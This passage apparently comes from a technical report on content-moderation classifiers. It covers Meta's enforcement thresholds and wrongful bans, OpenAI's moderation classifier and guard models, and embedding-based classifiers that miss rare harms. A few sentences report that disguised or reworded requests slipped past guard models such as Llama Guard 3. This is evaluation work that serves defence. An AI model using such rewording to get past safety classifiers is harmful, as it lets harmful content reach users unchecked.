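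It is much less clear how much of the overall increase came from those changes. Violent content doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, but Meta changed how reviewers labelled the samples during that time. Better labelling alone can raise the figure, as it did a year earlier, before the new policy, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

### Why the threshold's effect is hard to isolate

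Meta changed its rules in the same month as its enforcement. The new policy on hateful conduct allows more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. If a post broke the old rules but is acceptable under the new ones, views of it no longer count towards prevalence, and removing it is now a mistake. Prevalence and the measure of mistaken removals can therefore both change without any change in a threshold. Violent content falls under a different policy, so the rise in the table is less likely to be affected by the rule change than any figure for hate speech.

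Bullying often depends on who is speaking to whom, but according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, prevalence includes only cases that reviewers can recognize without a deeper understanding of the context. An increase in more personal bullying might therefore not show up in the figures. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so the figures for 2026 may not be fully comparable with earlier ones. Auditors had already warned in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) that different acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

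A cleaner test would keep the rules fixed, apply the old and new thresholds to randomly chosen groups of posts, and compare the results. Even then, the classifier being tested must not bias the estimates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers use the classifier's scores to help choose which views to sample, but low-scoring views can still be chosen, and the results are weighted to correct for the uneven selection. For example, if they sample one in 10 high-scoring views and one in 1,000 of the rest, each sampled high-scoring view counts as 10 views and each of the others as 1,000. The estimates then remain comparable when enforcement thresholds change, but weighting can't correct for a change in what counts as a violation.

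### Wrongly removed speech and missed harm

Meta begins its case with the number of people its mistakes affected. At the error rate it estimated for December 2024, it was wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of posts a day, perhaps more. People with little sympathy for the company's politics share this concern. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

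Waiting for a report also makes technical sense for bullying, because an insult between friends and an insult from a tormentor can contain the same words. A classifier given only the post may assign both the same score, in which case no threshold could separate them. A report from the target adds information that the post doesn't contain.

This approach depends on someone seeing the harm first and being willing to report it. Members of a group that shares hateful posts may not want to report them. The Bluesky audit found a similar gap in the kinds of harm left to human moderators.

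SMEX, another digital rights group, argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes mainly because it looks for fewer violations. Arithmetic supports part of this objection, since fewer removals mean fewer mistakes even if each removal is just as likely to be wrong. At 85% precision, 100 million removals would include 15 million mistakes, and 50 million would include 7.5 million. Meta's headline figures for the United States don't rule out this explanation. The later precision figures are a better answer, because making fewer removals doesn't by itself raise precision. However, precision would rise if the violations Meta stopped looking for were mainly of the kinds it had identified least accurately.

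Another critic, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). This finding is not directly comparable with Meta's estimates, which count views rather than comments. Meta has disputed that the policy is to blame for such trends, and the Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* covers one example.

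The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, has also found harmful posts that Meta left up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board found that a fake video of a British local politician contained hate speech against refugees, and it overturned Meta's decision to keep the video up. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) reports that this was one of two decisions criticizing Meta for failing to protect people from deepfakes. These rulings show that Meta missed harmful content, but they are weak evidence about thresholds. In the British case, Meta and the Board disagreed about whether the video should stay up, and a lower threshold would not have settled that disagreement.

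### Wrongful bans for child exploitation

Child sexual exploitation remained a priority for Meta's automated systems even as the company relied less on automation in some other areas. Missing this content does so much harm that the cost rule favours a low threshold. Meta's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the last. In July, Meta also widened the grounds for a ban. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, noted that users could now lose their accounts for liking or saving child abuse content, whereas the earlier guidelines mentioned only restrictions on certain features.

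That summer, many users said that Meta had banned them by mistake. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people had complained over several months about bans from Instagram and Facebook, including bans for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta never told her which post had led to the ban. She wondered whether Meta had flagged a photograph of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops because they looked younger. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

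A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the ban in June and upheld it. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again.

Meta often reversed bans that the BBC raised with it, but did not comment on them. It admitted that a separate fault, which it described to Social Media Today as "a technical error", had suspended Facebook Groups, but denied that there was a wider problem.

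Complaints to journalists can't establish an error rate, and some of the people complaining may have broken the rules. It's also uncertain whether a low threshold caused the wrongful bans. Ryan's case suggests that human review failed too. But large numbers of innocent people could lose their accounts even if Meta's decisions were usually right. In July 2025, Meta said that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 were wrong. If 90% were correct, 63,500 were wrong. We can't tell which estimate is closer from Meta's overall precision, because that figure averages over many kinds of violation and counts pieces of content, not banned accounts.

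A false accusation of child abuse also harms the user much more than losing a post, which weakens the case for using one low threshold for every response. A moderately high score could be enough to send an account to a trained reviewer, while a permanent ban could require much stronger evidence. This system would also need appeals that work, and complaints about Meta's appeals continued in 2026. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported in June that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that when users appealed a mistaken ban, AI often handled their cases again.

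## OpenAI's moderation classifier: harms that rarely occur

Classifiers have very few examples of some harms to learn from. Insults are easy to collect, but threats against an ethnic group or descriptions of self-harm are much rarer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of building a classifier for such harms. Markov, Zhang and colleagues built the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that scores text for developers. The paper describes the service as it was in 2022, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

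OpenAI's moderation classifier gave each text eight scores. Five covered the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered severe forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. Among prompts sampled from users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved threatening hate, so annotators who read 100,000 random prompts would find about 40 examples of the first and 17 of the second.

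### Choosing what to label

Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the texts that people label next. Each round had four steps:

1. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest model.
2. Three streams selected texts from this sample. One selected at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic. Another selected from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, because these were likely to be harmful. The third selected texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.
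3. The team merged the streams and limited the weight of large groups of similar origin. Weights grew with the square root of a group's size, so a group 100 times as large counted only 10 times as much.
4. Annotators labelled the selected texts, and the team trained a new model on the enlarged set.

To measure the benefit, the team compared this method with random sampling alone. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 production texts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and added them to the training set. The selected texts contained these shares of harm:

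| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

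Active learning found at least ten times as many examples as random sampling in every category, but the largest gain, 22 times as many examples of threatening hate, is the least certain. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random sampling found about two such examples in 6,000 texts and active learning found about 40. One more example in the random sample would have lowered the ratio considerably. Small counts may also explain why the rates of self-harm and threatening hate in the random sample are about twice those in the larger sample of prompts.

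The resulting models also performed better, with an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) up to 10 times higher in rare categories. AUPRC can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain must be over a model with an AUPRC of 0.1 or less. A classifier that ranks at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate.

### Harm the model doesn't suspect

Two of the three streams select texts by the model's own scores, one taking high scores and the other uncertain ones. If the model scores some kind of harm near 0, only the random stream can select examples of it. At a base rate of 0.017%, that stream must draw about 5,900 texts, on average, to find one example.

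In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a small language model to find the 1.34% of comments in a social media collection that contained hate speech against religious groups. The first training set had 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. The researchers then used different selection methods to choose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds, and measured recall on hate against the other groups, such as Jews and Christians.

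When the method selected the comments the model was most uncertain about, recall on the other groups was 2%, compared with 17% with random selection. A method that ignored the scores and selected comments unlike those already labelled reached 55%. The uncertainty method failed because the model misclassified attacks on these groups as harmless with high confidence, so the method rarely selected them.

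Uncertainty sampling doesn't always fail this way. In a similar test on news articles, it recovered 90% of the topic missing from the first set, probably because the topics were easier to tell apart. Silcock and Löwe also didn't test OpenAI's combination of streams, which includes a random one. But Markov and colleagues hadn't tried selecting for diversity, because it took too much computation. Their overall figures for each category also can't show whether some kinds of hate were missing.

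### Synthetic examples

For self-harm and graphic violence, the team struggled to find public data to train even a first model, so they had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write examples. They varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and the time of the event. In one prompt, they requested a forum post about self-harm that contained the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm", which prevents a classifier from relying on that phrase. When a category was still short of examples after several rounds of active learning, the team gave a language model real examples to imitate and had annotators label the results.

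The team also used synthetic text to correct false associations. Like Perspective, early versions of the classifier treated some identity terms as evidence of abuse, and one gave "black women." a high score for hate. The team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with groups of people or with objects such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful.

A second experiment compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public texts, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added another 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic. AUPRC on production traffic changed as follows in five of the categories:

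| Category | Public texts | With synthetic texts | With production texts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts improved the classifier's performance on both hate categories, had little effect on self-harm and worsened performance on graphic violence. Real traffic improved performance on all five categories, which is a strong reason to do the search described above despite the effort it takes. Performance fell when the team added twice as many generated examples as they had labelled ones, without checking the labels.

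### Why accuracy is a poor audit

Annotators make mistakes, so the team had auditors check their labels. Accuracy, the share of labels on which annotator and auditor agree, is misleading for rare harms. If 0.04% of texts involve self-harm, an annotator who marks everything harmless misses every case but still agrees with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time.

Markov and colleagues audited 20 texts in each category: 10 that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model had scored above 0.5. The first group exposes texts that annotators wrongly labelled harmful, and the second can reveal harmful texts that they missed. They then calculated F1, which ignores true negatives, so the large number of harmless texts can't inflate it. The audit would still miss harmful texts that both the annotators and the model overlooked.

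The team also searched the training data for wrong labels. They split the data in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. People then checked a sample of the texts where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the texts in dispute.

### How rarity lowers scores

Even a well-trained classifier should usually give rare harms low scores. At a base rate of 0.017%, about one text in 5,900 contains threatening hate. A calibrated score of 0.5 means a text is as likely to contain threatening hate as not, so its wording must be about 5,900 times as common in threatening hate as in other text. For self-harm, with a base rate of 0.04%, the wording must be about 2,500 times as common.

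Suppose that three texts each contain evidence that raises the odds 1,000-fold, but for different categories:

| Category | Base rate | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | 0.29 |
| Threatening hate | 0.017% | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first text. The low scores for the other two are correct, because 85% of texts that score 0.15 for threatening hate are harmless.

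Under Elkan's rule, the best threshold for calibrated scores depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so rarity alone doesn't justify a lower threshold. But the balance between the two errors differs between categories. If missing threatening hate is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for that category should be 1/11, or about 0.09, which would catch the text that scored 0.15. If the two errors are equally bad for sexual content, its threshold should stay at 0.5.

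Real scores may also be miscalibrated by different amounts in different categories. Adding synthetic harmful texts makes a harm more common in the training data than in traffic, which can inflate its scores, and developers add more of these texts for some categories than for others. So each category needs its own threshold, set with labelled traffic from that category.

### Thresholds that work together

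With separate thresholds, each category a system checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of eight categories flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, a harmless text has a 0.995⁸, or 96.1%, chance of passing all eight, so the system flags 3.9% of harmless texts. With 13 categories, it would flag 6.3%. To keep the total at 0.5% with eight categories, each could flag only about 0.06%.

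In practice, mistakes overlap, because a text that wrongly triggers the threatening-hate score will often wrongly trigger the hate score too. The share of texts wrongly flagged across eight categories could be from 0.5%, if all eight flag the same texts, to 4%, if no two flag the same text. An operator therefore needs to measure false positives for the whole system.

Son and colleagues developed a way to set all the thresholds at once. The operator chooses a minimum precision for the combined decision, and the method looks for the thresholds that give the highest recall:

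1. It replaces each score with its rank within its category, so that all categories share a scale.
2. It calculates precision and recall at the current thresholds, with a heavy penalty if precision is below the minimum.
3. It moves every threshold in the direction that improves the result, and repeats. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes no decisions at all, so to find the direction the method treats the sharp cutoff as a smooth slope.

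They tested it on nine categories of Korean hate speech, where a post counted as harmful if its score in any category was above that category's threshold. With precision required to be at least 95%, the joint method reached a recall of 85.3%. Choosing the thresholds one category at a time gave 48.8%, and using 0.5 for every category failed to reach the required precision. On 23,596 items from a mobile app, joint thresholds gave a relative increase in recall of 6.5% over thresholds chosen by experts, at a precision of 98.5%.

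Joint thresholds can do better because a category the classifier handles well can make up for one it handles badly. If one category produces 900 flags at 99% precision and another produces 100 at 60%, the combined precision is just over 95%. Requiring 95% precision from each category would remove many of the second category's flags.

But because the method maximizes overall recall, it can also miss more cases of a rare harm in order to catch more of a common one. An operator who cares about the rare harm should set a minimum recall for that category.

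### The moderation service in 2026

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, a classifier for text and images built on GPT-4o, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories and still describes active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples, so the 2022 method remains in use.

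On OpenAI's test of public texts, AUPRC ranged from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Every severe or narrow category scored lower than the broad one it belongs to. For example, threatening hate scored 0.711, compared with 0.790 for hate in general. The lower scores may partly reflect the rarity of these categories in the test data, since AUPRC tends to be lower for rarer categories even when the classifier ranks their texts equally well.

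Developers receive a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. OpenAI tells them to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not to block content automatically. For example, a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. A contributor to the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* writes that OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds for its flags, and infers that they differ from 0.5.

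As with Perspective, custom thresholds may stop working well when the model changes. In 2024, OpenAI described the new scores as calibrated and promised more consistency in future versions, but its current guide still warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer who posts as adharbertwork reported that switching from the previous model raised their flags from about 10 a day to about 1,000, despite custom thresholds.

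OpenAI's moderation classifier misses some harms at any sensible threshold. It checks images in only six categories, all concerning violence, self-harm or sexual content. An image sent without text gets a score of exactly 0 in the other seven, including hate. Even in a supported category, a lower threshold may help little. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested the classifier on AI-generated images at its default threshold and at a "conservative" one that flags more. At the conservative threshold, precision for self-harm fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, but recall reached only 19.7%, meaning about four in five self-harm images still passed.

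### Classifiers that read the policy

If examples of a harm are too scarce to train on, a written description of the harm might replace them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes this approach. It is a pair of guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content is harmful. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a policy along with the content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach for new harms and for risks with too few examples, but found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

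The model returns a label instead of a trained score, so an operator who gets too many false alarms has to edit the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises keeping the policy to roughly 400 to 600 tokens and including examples of content that violates it and content that doesn't. OpenAI also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

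The wording of a moderation policy can affect how much a model flags as much as a threshold does. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that adding detailed rules to short definitions of each harm roughly halved the share of Bluesky posts that general-purpose models flagged. With the full policy, the four main models caught 58% to 67% of the unsafe posts in a random sample, but 45% to 69% of their flags were false alarms.

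Those posts had a base rate of 2.7%, about 160 times the 0.017% rate of threatening hate in OpenAI's prompts. At the lower rate, a guard model that reads a policy would still raise about 59 false alarms for every real case if it had perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

Long policies cause further errors. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which of a policy's rules each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. The test was strict, because the average conversation broke five or six rules and a single error counted as failure. When the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context supplied, the 2.0% rose to 42.3%. This improvement suggests that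 the model can apply most rules individually but has trouble combining them.

Reasoning already takes a lot of computation, and judging rules separately takes more. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computation on an internal version of this system, called Safety Reasoner. It therefore uses a cascade for self-harm and biology, in which small, fast classifiers screen the traffic and Safety Reasoner judges what they pass on. The small classifiers need thresholds low enough for high recall, because Safety Reasoner never receives what they miss. They also still need labelled examples of rare harms, even when the policy describes those harms clearly.

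## Classifiers built on embeddings: why some harms are thinly represented

Developers can build the small, fast classifier at the front of a cascade by training only a small scoring layer on top of an existing encoder, a model that turns each text into an embedding. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this kind that the Singapore government uses to screen chatbot prompts and answers. It feeds embeddings from OpenAI into a scoring layer that takes less than two minutes to retrain. A similar layer can instead take a chatbot's internal activations as input, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

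The encoder in such a system stays fixed, so how well the classifier handles a kind of harm depends on where the encoder places examples of it and how the scoring layer weighs those positions.

### From embedding to score

The simplest scoring layer is logistic regression. For an embedding z, it computes

score = σ(w·z + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and w·z is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b moves all scores up or down. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns w·z + b into a score between 0 and 1. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to embeddings of 384 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how it can fail. Suppose training produced w = (4, 0.5) and b = −3.

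| Text | Embedding | w·z + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Rare harm | (0, 1.5) | −2.25 | 0.095 |
| Harmless text | (0.2, 0.2) | −2.1 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches the common harm but misses the rare one. Lowering it to 0.09 catches both but also flags the harmless text, which scores higher than the rare harm. If most harmless texts lie near (0.2, 0.2), the operator would flag almost everything. No threshold can catch the rare harm without flagging the harmless text, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

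The embedding places the rare harm far enough from the harmless text for a classifier to separate them. With w = (4, 4), the rare harm would score 0.95 and the harmless text 0.20. The rare harm scores low at the weights in the table because the second weight is small, and that weight is small because few training examples raise it. At each training step, an example changes the weights in proportion to (label − score) × z, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. At the weights in the table, one example of the rare harm raises the second weight by 0.905 × 1.5, or 1.36, and one harmless text lowers it by 0.109 × 0.2, or 0.022. About 62 harmless texts therefore cancel one example of the rare harm.

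In other cases the encoder causes the problem. If it had also placed the rare harm at (0.2, 0.2), the two texts would get the same score whatever the classifier's weights were.

Lowering the threshold works when a harm scores low but still above harmless texts. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 disguised requests that scored about 0.05 on average, and their default threshold of 0.25 caught none of them. A threshold of 0.03 caught all 60, and they report no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the classifier's 95.2% precision at the 0.25 threshold, which means some harmless prompts scored above 0.25. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar case, in which rewording requests barely changed how well Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, ranked them. Yet in one group of requests that the model had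 flagged in their plain versions, it flagged only 11% after rewording.

A harm can be thinly represented for four reasons. It may have few training examples, its examples may differ widely from one another, it may depend on intent or context, or it may appear in a language or dialect that is scarce in the encoder's training data.

### Few training examples

Tan and colleagues report an F1 of 88.1% for LionGuard 2 at classifying Singaporean English as safe or unsafe. But for individual categories, F1 ranged from about 30% to 70% across the seven moderation systems they compared.

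AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) trained logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings to sort Arabic prompts into seven categories. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* reports the recall and number of training examples for each category.

| Category | Training examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 4,592 | 0.99 |
| Harm to others | 3,039 | 0.74 |
| Self-harm | 2,722 | 0.85 |
| Harassment | 2,254 | 0.82 |
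| Fraud and deception | 1,764 | 0.89 |
| Bullying | 1,517 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 943 | 0.90 |

Hate speech had the fewest examples but the second-highest recall, while harm to others had three times as many examples and the lowest recall. Recall here is the share of prompts that the classifier put in the right category, so a threat labelled as bullying counts as a miss even though a moderation system might still have blocked it. These figures come from development data, and average recall over the seven categories fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on the final test. Still, even the smallest of these categories had hundreds of examples, and above that level the number of examples did not predict recall well.

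In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested whether a small classifier still recognized four topics as unsafe after they removed all examples of those topics from its training data. F1 changed by about one point or less for violence, fraud and disinformation, but fell from 87.3% to 62.2% for copyright violations. If the test for each topic contained only harmful prompts, precision was 100% and recall for copyright fell from about 77% to 45%.

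A likely explanation is that requests about violence or fraud resemble other harmful requests that remained in the training data, while a request to reproduce a song or a book looks like an ordinary request for text. If so, having few training examples matters most for harms that don't resemble any other harm in the training set. But the resemblance has to be close. Silcock and Löwe's classifier, trained on hate against Muslims, at first missed most attacks on other religious groups.

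Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a clearer link between scarce training data and harmful answers, although they studied refusals, not a classifier. They trained three language models to refuse harmful requests, then sorted the training and test prompts into 12 categories. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 38.6% of the test prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the prompts in these categories and to 16.5% of the others.

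The individual categories fit the pattern less well. Political campaigning made up 1.7% of the training prompts, and the models failed on 43.5% of those in the test. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training prompts, but the models never failed on it. One difference may be that requests about child abuse can be recognized by their subject, while most requests for help with a political campaign are legitimate.

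The researchers also tried training on the same examples but introducing them in order of difficulty. Failure rates fell to 7.5% in the scarce categories and 4.4% in the others. The scarce categories improved by more percentage points, but both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the models were still about 1.7 times as likely to fail on a scarce category.

### Minority collapse

A network that chooses one of several categories has a weight vector for each. The better a category's vector matches the embedding, the higher the probability the network assigns to that category. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to these vectors when some categories have many more examples than others. To make the mathematics tractable, they ignored how a network produces its embeddings and let training move each example's embedding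 anywhere, within a limit on the average length of the embeddings. A similar limit applied to the weight vectors.

When all categories are the same size, the best solution spreads the vectors as far apart as possible. With ten categories, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Let R be the size of a common category divided by the size of a rare one. As R grows, the angles between the rare categories' vectors shrink. Beyond a certain value of R, these vectors coincide, and the network then gives all the rare categories equal probabilities for any given input.

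Fang and colleagues call the merging of rare categories' vectors minority collapse. It happens because training minimizes the total error over all examples. Most examples belong to common categories, so separating those categories reduces the error most, and the limit on the vectors' length leaves little room for separating the rare ones. The researchers proved that the differences between the rare categories' vectors shrink to zero as R, the ratio of examples in a common category to examples in a rare one, goes to infinity. In their numerical experiments, the vectors coincided at a finite R.

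The same thing happened in real networks trained on small images of clothes, animals and vehicles. One experiment kept five or six images in each rare category and added images only to the common ones. By the time R reached 1,000, accuracy on the rare categories had fallen, although the network still had just as many examples of them.

Real moderation classifiers break several of the model's assumptions:

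- A fixed encoder cannot move its embeddings during training. Even an encoder that developers do retrain can't place every example wherever it likes.
- Many moderation classifiers score each category separately, so that one text can count as both hateful and violent. In Fang and colleagues' model, the probabilities must add up to 1, so categories compete.
- Scoring layers normally include the constant b, which the model leaves out.
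- The theory describes networks after very long training. The image networks went through their data 350 times, while developers often stop much sooner.

Minority collapse also merges rare categories with one another, but a system may still be able to tell them apart from harmless text. If three rare harms collapse together, none can have a probability above one-third. A threshold of 0.5 on each would then miss all three, but a threshold on their sum could still catch them. For a scoring layer on a fixed encoder, the problem is closer to the case where 62 harmless texts cancel one rare example.

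### Categories with varied members

"Harm to others" did badly in the Arabic test despite its 3,039 examples. AlDahoul and Zaki explain that the category is broad and overlaps with others, since bullying, harassment and fraud all harm someone else.

A varied category is harder for a linear scoring layer even without such overlap. Suppose a category contains six kinds of harm whose embeddings have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. A weight vector of length 1 that treats the six equally adds only 1/√6, or about 0.41, to w·z for each. If the embeddings were all close together, the vector could point in their direction and add about 1. Larger weights can make up the difference, but they also raise the scores of harmless texts whose embeddings lie partly in those directions.

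In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a rough picture of which categories vary most. They collected about 80,000 harmful texts written by 23 language models, computed an embedding for each and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Hate, privacy violations and sexual content formed tight, separate clusters. Fraud and illicit activity were more spread out and partly overlapped with other categories.

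The plot is weak evidence about distance. Ma and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. It can enlarge a dense cluster and shrink a sparse one, so a cluster that looks wide may not be wide in the embedding itself. A sounder test would measure distances in the original embedding, for example from each text to its 16 nearest neighbours, a measure Ma and colleagues use to compare how varied the models' texts are.

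The spread also depends on how people define the categories. In HarmProfile, fraud combines six subcategories, from phishing to academic dishonesty, and illicit activity combines another six, from money laundering to human trafficking. The three tight categories have only three or four subcategories each. But a varied category isn't always difficult, since recall for fraud was 0.89 in the Arabic test.

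### Harm that depends on intent or context

Some harmful texts use the same words as harmless ones. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier had an F1 of 100% for toxic language and hate speech, but only 77.4% for social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, which people can express politely.

Better training data can help if the wording reveals the intent. Islam and Surdeanu also tested their classifier on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The mid-sized version wrongly flagged 40.0% of these prompts when trained on one public dataset and 5.6% when trained on another.

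But sometimes the information isn't in the text. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines pairs of prompts and answers, of which 3.6% were harmful. When the researchers gave their best classifier only the prompt, its AUPRC was 0.052, barely better than random ranking. Almost all of the classifier's ability came from reading the answer. The researchers did not test a classifier trained on prompts alone, which might do better, but no encoder can represent information missing from its input. The operator has to supply more context, such as the answer, the earlier conversation or, as with bullying on Facebook, a report from the target.

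### Languages and dialects

Tan and colleagues compared encoders by training the same scoring layer on the same examples with each. With OpenAI's encoder, F1 was 88.1% on Singlish, the Singaporean form of English that mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and 66.6% on Tamil. With one of Cohere's encoders, F1 was 61.1% on Singlish and 3.8% on Tamil.

The training data contained little or no text purely in Tamil, which probably contributed to the low scores. The shortage can't explain the gap between the two encoders, because both had the same examples. Tan and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.5 throughout. If some of the harmful Tamil texts scored just below it, a lower threshold for Tamil would catch them.

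Adding examples did not solve the problem either. The team used a language model to translate local comments into Tamil and Malay, but training on the translations lowered F1. After reading some of them, the researchers suspected that the translations had lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. If a translation is mild but keeps the label "harmful", the classifier learns to flag harmless text.

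To choose better embeddings, *OMNIGUARD* (2025) compares the layers of an open language model, picks the one whose embeddings are most alike for the same content in different languages, and trains a small classifier on that layer. If the embedding of a Tamil threat is close to that of its English translation, English examples of a rare harm can help the classifier catch the same harm in Tamil. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be applied to a closed encoder such as OpenAI's.

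### Finer categories and near-miss examples

If a broad category lacks examples of some kinds of harm, developers can divide it and write examples for each part. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes a large-scale version of this approach. The researchers wrote 46 policies covering harmful and harmless content, divided them into 2,940 subcategories and had language models generate examples for each.

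Every harmful subcategory also has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For example, "accelerant" and "ignition point" appear both in requests for help with arson and in questions about investigating fires. A classifier that relies on those words will get one of the two wrong, so training on both pushes it to use other evidence. These harmless counterparts make up 47.9% of HaloGuard's 1.26 million training and test records, compared with 35.0% for harmful examples.

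The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks. That was higher than any other open guard model in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. HaloGuard generates a label instead of scoring a fixed embedding, but developers could train either kind of classifier on such data. The benchmark averages don't show whether detection of rare harms improved, or how much the fine categories, the near misses, and the amount of data each contributed.

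Fine categories also spread the data thinly. HaloGuard has about 430 records per subcategory on average, or about nine per language if they were divided evenly among its 46 languages. The HaloGuard report also lists inconsistent boundaries between subcategories and wrong labels as risks. Generated examples can also make a classifier worse, as they did for graphic violence in OpenAI's moderation classifier.

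Near misses probably need to be realistic texts. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), a study of classification with rare categories in general, tested artificial points placed between a rare category and the category most easily confused with it, and found that they did not help. The most confusable category was often a common one, so the points could pull the rare category's weights towards the common category. A realistic question about fire investigation differs from a request about arson in a way that matters, whereas a point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any text.

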